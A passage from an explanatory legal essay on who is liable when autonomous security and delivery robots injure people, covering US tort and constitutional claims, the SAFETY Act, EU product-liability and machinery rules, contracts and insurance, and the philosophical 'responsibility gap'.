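The owners in *Katko* and *Ceballos* used devices that were likely to maim, while this hospital meant only to block people. But it did mean to confine anyone who failed the badge check, so the paramedic could also claim false imprisonment. An honest mistake about someone's identity is usually no defence to that claim.

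### Dividing the bill

A jury might put 35% of the fault on the manufacturer, 25% on the hospital, 20% on the installer, 15% on the software supplier and 5% on the security firm. The installer's share of a $2 million award would be $400,000. If the installer has only $100,000 of insurance and no other money, some states let the paramedic collect the missing $300,000 from the other defendants, but in states where each defendant owes only its own share, she loses it.

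She usually can't sue her own employer, the ambulance company, because workers' compensation replaces that claim. Workers' compensation would pay some of her costs sooner, whoever was at fault.

### Delivery robots in court

The closest real test of these rules is a suit against Starship Technologies, which makes and runs food delivery robots. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* describes the claims from court records. On 22 September 2023, Trudy Perez, a 73-year-old parking attendant at Arizona State University, tried to walk behind a Starship robot that had just crossed in front of her. She alleges that it reversed without warning, struck her lower leg and knocked her down, causing permanent injuries.

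Perez claims both strict product liability and negligence. She has also sued an unnamed remote operator, because Arizona requires companies to have someone who actively monitors each delivery robot and can take physical control. Her lawyers allege that the operator either failed to intervene or steered the robot into her. The robot's command log should show whether the operator was steering. If so, the claim that the self-driving software was defective is much weaker.

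Starship denies liability. Its lawyers argue that Perez contributed to the accident and that she already had some of her health problems, according to Kurir's *Robot nije stao ni nakon pada žene*. The first argument may have some force for the initial contact, since she chose to walk close behind a moving machine, but it has much less for what followed. Mehr News, summarising a report in The Independent, describes a police report that the robot moved a few metres away and then reversed towards her again while she was on the ground. The case is due in court in early 2027.

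Because Starship both built and operated the robot, Perez avoids most of the disputes our paramedic would face, in which companies blame each other. Her suit is therefore a poor guide to how courts will divide fault among five companies. *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) reports that a New Jersey cyclist plans to sue two companies, Uber and an autonomous vehicle company, after a robot allegedly hit him.

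### If a county ran the hospital

If the hospital were public, the plaintiff could also bring a constitutional claim. Section 1983, a federal statute, lets people sue state and local officials who violate their constitutional rights, including the Fourth Amendment right against unreasonable seizures.

The paramedic would have to show that the robot seized her. In *Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that a seizure requires officials to stop someone by means they intended to use. The Court said that if an empty police car slips its brake and pins a passer-by against a wall, that is probably a civil wrong but not a seizure. The county's robot is different because the county put it there to stop people. The misread badge would not help the county, because the Court also said that seizing the wrong person is still a seizure.

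Individual officials could then plead qualified immunity. This defence protects them from paying damages unless they violated a right that earlier law had clearly established, and courts usually look for a precedent with similar facts. Because the technology is new, there is unlikely to be a precedent about a gate robot, so the manager who approved it would probably be protected. An operator on the county's payroll who saw that she was hurt and deliberately left her pinned would have a weaker defence, because courts do not always require a similar precedent when the abuse is obvious. The police officers in the Kenwood suit could raise qualified immunity against any federal claim.

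A county has no qualified immunity, but it is liable only for violations caused by its own policy or custom, not automatically for what its employees do. It is often hard to prove that an officer's conduct reflected county policy. Automation may make this easier, because a robot's settings are a written record of how the county chose to treat people with invalid badges. A plaintiff would still have to prove that the choice was unreasonable. Many states also cap damages in ordinary negligence claims against public bodies and set short deadlines for giving notice.

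### The SAFETY Act

The SAFETY Act of 2002, printed in the United States Code's *Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies* (2023), also protects some security companies. It limits what sellers of approved anti-terrorism products owe after an act of terrorism. Congress passed it after the attacks of 11 September 2001 because it worried that fear of lawsuits would keep useful products off the market.

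The SAFETY Act offers two levels of protection. The first, designation, caps the seller's total liability at the amount of insurance that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) requires it to carry. It also rules out punitive damages and reduces victims' awards by what they receive from other sources. If DHS required $10 million of cover and victims had valid claims of $50 million against the seller, they would recover only a fifth of that amount from the seller.

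Certification adds a presumption that the seller has a complete defence. A victim can overcome this presumption only by showing fraud or wilful misconduct in what the seller told the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). A company seeking certification must show that its product will perform as intended and is safe to use, according to DHS's *Certifications*.

| Product | How it detects | Protection |
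|---|---|---|
| Omnilert Gun Detect | Camera software | Designation; approved March 2025, expires March 2030 |
| ZeroEyes | Camera software | Designation, according to the company; an earlier approval ran from March 2022 to February 2025 |
| Evolv Express | Walk-through scanner | Designation; first approved March 2022, current approval expires March 2032 |
| Guardian, from Shooter Detection Systems | Indoor gunshot detector | The company announced certification |
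| ShotSpotter | Outdoor microphones | The company announced designation and certification in 2010 |

The dates for Omnilert and Evolv come from successive versions of the Department of Homeland Security's *Approved Technologies*. The Kansas City Defender's *Eight Police Cars Swarm a Black Teen* dates Evolv's designation to 2025, but the department's list shows Evolv Express was approved three years earlier. The article also reports critics' complaint that a liability shield written for counterterrorism now covers the surveillance of schoolchildren.

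Vendors present the protection as a selling point. ZeroEyes co-founder Sam Alaimo told Urgent Communications that the protection would shield a school from claims if a shooting there was a terrorist incident. ShotSpotter was less careful in its 2010 announcement, which said that certification protected customers from claims arising from terrorism "and criminal violence." The protection applies only to events that the Secretary of Homeland Security has designated as acts of terrorism, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Benefits To Your Company*.

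The statutory definition of terrorism is broad because it does not require a political motive. An unlawful act qualifies if it causes harm in the United States and the attacker used, or tried to use, a weapon or other means of inflicting mass destruction, injury or loss. A school shooting could qualify, but the definition covers only acts that the Secretary determines meet these requirements.

In 2018 MGM Resorts sued victims of the October 2017 shooting at its Las Vegas concert venue, asking courts to declare that it owed them nothing because its security contractor was certified under the SAFETY Act. The Department of Homeland Security replied that its Secretary had not determined that the attack was terrorism (Claims Journal, 2018). MGM argued that a court could decide that for itself (Faegre Drinker, 2018). Brian Finch, a lawyer who specialises in the Act, told the ABA Journal that Congress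 had not intended judges to make that decision, and the wording of the statute favours his reading. He also said that the contractor's certification would not cover MGM's own security work. Cedar City News' *Lawsuits against Vegas shooting victims may hinge on Department of Homeland Security* (2018) noted that nobody had ever used the Act to avoid liability after mass violence. No court settled the argument, because MGM agreed in 2019 to pay victims up to $800 million.

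Police handcuffed Taki Allen after a false alarm over a bag of crisps. There was no attack for the Secretary to designate, so Omnilert's approval does not protect it against his suit. For the approval to protect Omnilert in the Antioch case, the Secretary would have to designate the shooting, and Omnilert would have to show that the approval covers a shooting that happened two months before it was granted.

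On an ordinary night, the Act would not limit our paramedic's claim against the robot's manufacturer either. But suppose the manufacturer held a designation under the Act, and she was running to help victims of a bombing that the Secretary had designated as terrorism. Her injury might then count as "relating to" the attack, in which case the cap would apply and she could receive far less for the same broken pelvis.

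### Product liability in the European Union

European law will soon make her claim against the manufacturer much easier. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products that companies put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026. The original text covered only products sold after that date, and the old law covered only those sold before it, so neither would have applied to a robot sold on 9 December itself. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* fixed this by changing the date to "after 8 December". Member states have to pass their own laws to put the directive into effect.

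Suppose a European hospital bought the robot in January 2027. Several of the directive's rules would help the paramedic:

- Software counts as a product, so she can sue the software supplier as well as the robot's manufacturer. If both are outside the EU, she can sue the importer.
- If she presents a plausible case, the court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results from rainy nights. The court must protect trade secrets, but if the company fails to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective.
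- The court also presumes a defect if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction hurt her.
- If the technology is too complex for her to prove her case without excessive difficulty, she may need to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely.

The companies can rebut all of these presumptions. For instance, they might dispute that a misread badge is an obvious malfunction. Her lawyers would do better to point to the 40 seconds that the robot held an injured woman against a wall.

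The directive also shifts the risk of an insolvent installer from the claimant to the manufacturer. A manufacturer's liability is not reduced because someone else contributed to the accident, so the claimant could recover the full amount from the manufacturer and leave it to pursue the others. Only the claimant's own fault, or that of someone she is legally responsible for, can reduce the award. A manufacturer also cannot avoid liability because a later software update introduced the fault, if it controlled the updates.

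The directive offers less to other people in these cases. It compensates death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some losses of property and data. A shopper thrown out by staff over a false face match may suffer only humiliation, which it does not cover. A student shot after a gun detector missed the weapon has a better argument, because courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent harm failed to do so.

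The directive's main omission is the deployer. An installer that substantially modifies the robot can become its legal manufacturer, but a hospital that only switches it on does not. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, including claims against users of AI. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A claim against the hospital or the security firm therefore depends on national law, which varies by member state.

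### European safety rules

Two sets of safety rules will matter to such claims, because a product that breaks a mandatory rule can be presumed defective. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires autonomous mobile machines to have a supervisory function that lets a person stop them remotely. If a machine's control system can change its behaviour through learning, the machine must stay within its defined task and space, and its makers must ensure that it can be corrected at any time.

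It also requires such machines to record data about safety decisions and keep it for a year. The paramedic has three years to sue under the Product Liability Directive, but the data may be deleted after one, so her lawyer should ask for it immediately.

The AI Act has the more detailed rules on human oversight. Suppliers of high-risk systems must design them so that a person can understand their limits, resist automation bias, disregard their output and stop them. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. These duties were due to start in August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as biometric identification and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The December 2027 date probably would not apply to a robot that reads badges, because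 it does not identify people by their bodies. The Machinery Regulation will apply to the hospital's robot sooner.

An operator watching 12 sites would be a poor fit for either set of rules, because a stop button does little to serve the purpose of those rules if the person responsible for it is looking at another screen.

### Contracts and insurance

The companies will have tried to settle much of this between themselves before the robot arrived. In an indemnity, one company promises to cover another's losses. If the hospital had agreed to indemnify the manufacturer against all injury claims, it would owe the manufacturer's 35% share, $700,000, as well as its own $500,000. The hospital would then pay $1.2 million, although the jury found it only a quarter to blame. The broadest indemnities are unenforceable in some courts and under some statutes.

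A liability cap, by contrast, can leave the manufacturer with most of the loss. Suppose the software supplier's contract limits what it owes the manufacturer to one year's fees, $50,000. If a European court makes the manufacturer pay the full $2 million, the manufacturer can recover only $50,000 from the supplier under the contract, even though the supplier concealed the problem with rain.

Neither clause binds the paramedic, who signed nothing, and the Product Liability Directive expressly prevents companies from limiting by contract what they owe an injured person. But contracts affect safety as well as cost. A supplier whose losses are capped at $50,000 has little financial reason to spend $200,000 on testing in the rain. Seyfarth's *The AI-Driven Evolution of Robotics* (2026), a law firm's advice to businesses, suggests exempting safety-critical failures from the usual caps. It also recommends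 that contracts specify human controls and let buyers audit their vendors. An audit might have uncovered the rain data before the robot hurt anyone.

An indemnity is worth only what the company behind it can pay, so insurance often determines what the victim receives. Mehr News reports that Arizona requires delivery robot companies to carry at least $100,000 of liability insurance for each robot. That minimum would pay for a broken wrist but would cover only a twentieth of the paramedic's losses.

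Insurers have also begun to exclude AI from some policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude injuries arising from generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. A simple badge reader should fall outside such a clause. It is less clear whether the robot would if its next version uses a general-purpose AI model to interpret camera images and decide whether to block someone. The hospital might then lose its cover because of a software update it barely noticed. Some insurers have drafted wider exclusions for other types of policy that apply to any use of AI. A buyer should therefore check its policy before each major update as well as when it buys the robot.

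Exclusions are useful when they lead to safety checks that the installer neglected. For example, an insurer may cover the robot only after someone has measured its force and tested its release.

### Could nobody be responsible?

Paying for an injury is different from deserving blame for it. Some philosophers argue that machines that learn can cause harm that nobody is to blame for. Andreas Matthias named this the "responsibility gap" in a 2004 article.

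1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know enough about its behaviour and control it.
2. A machine that learns from experience changes the rules it follows, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict or control it.
3. They are therefore not responsible for some of the harm it causes.
4. The machine is not a moral agent, so it isn't responsible either.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that its usual ways of assigning responsibility will sometimes fail.

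Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007).

1. A war can be just only if someone is responsible for the wrongful deaths in it.
2. Programmers who disclosed a weapon's limits are not responsible for what it later chooses to do, much as parents are not responsible for their adult children.
3. The officer who sends the weapon into battle does not choose its targets, so it would be unfair to blame the officer.
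4. Nobody can punish a machine, because it cannot suffer.
5. With no one left to hold responsible, using the weapon is wrong.

In a 2013 reply to Sparrow, Marcus Schulzke argued that responsibility can be shared among the people who decide how and where to use autonomous weapons. More generally, a person who knowingly exposes others to a risk can be responsible for the harm without knowing who will suffer it or when. For example, an owner who lets a dog off its lead knowing it might bite can be responsible for a bite they couldn't predict.

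The reply is clearly correct on the facts of the paramedic's case. If the software misreads one badge in 10,000 and the robot checks 200 people a day, it will wrongly block someone about every 50 days. Anyone who asked for the error rate would have known to expect this, even though the hospital could not have known that the paramedic would be next. People also controlled everything that turned a misreading into a fracture, including the wall, the force and the missing reverse movement. Matthias's second premise does not apply to a badge reader that stays the same after installation. The real danger is that each of the five parties can blame the other four, but courts routinely decide how to divide the blame. They can also hold people responsible who never touched the equipment, as the Aricell prison sentences show.

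The gap is more plausible under different facts. Suppose the robot keeps learning, and after a year it begins to treat anyone who runs as an intruder, though no test had suggested it would. The installer has left plenty of room, the robot backs away at once, and an alert operator stops it within two seconds, but the paramedic trips over it and breaks her wrist. Somebody still chose to let the robot keep learning near an emergency department, but if they had tested it thoroughly and limited what it could do, it is hard to say they deserve blame.

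Compensation without a culprit may be acceptable for a broken wrist, and strict liability exists partly for accidents in which nobody was careless. It is less satisfying for a death, which money cannot repair, so Sparrow's argument has more force against a sentry gun than against a gate. Compensation is not certain either. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the robot could not have revealed the defect. That is close to the situation Matthias described, and it could leave the paramedic with neither a culprit nor compensation from the manufacturer. The directive lets member states remove this defence for particular kinds of product where the public interest justifies it, and robots that keep learning while they use force on people would be a sensible first choice.
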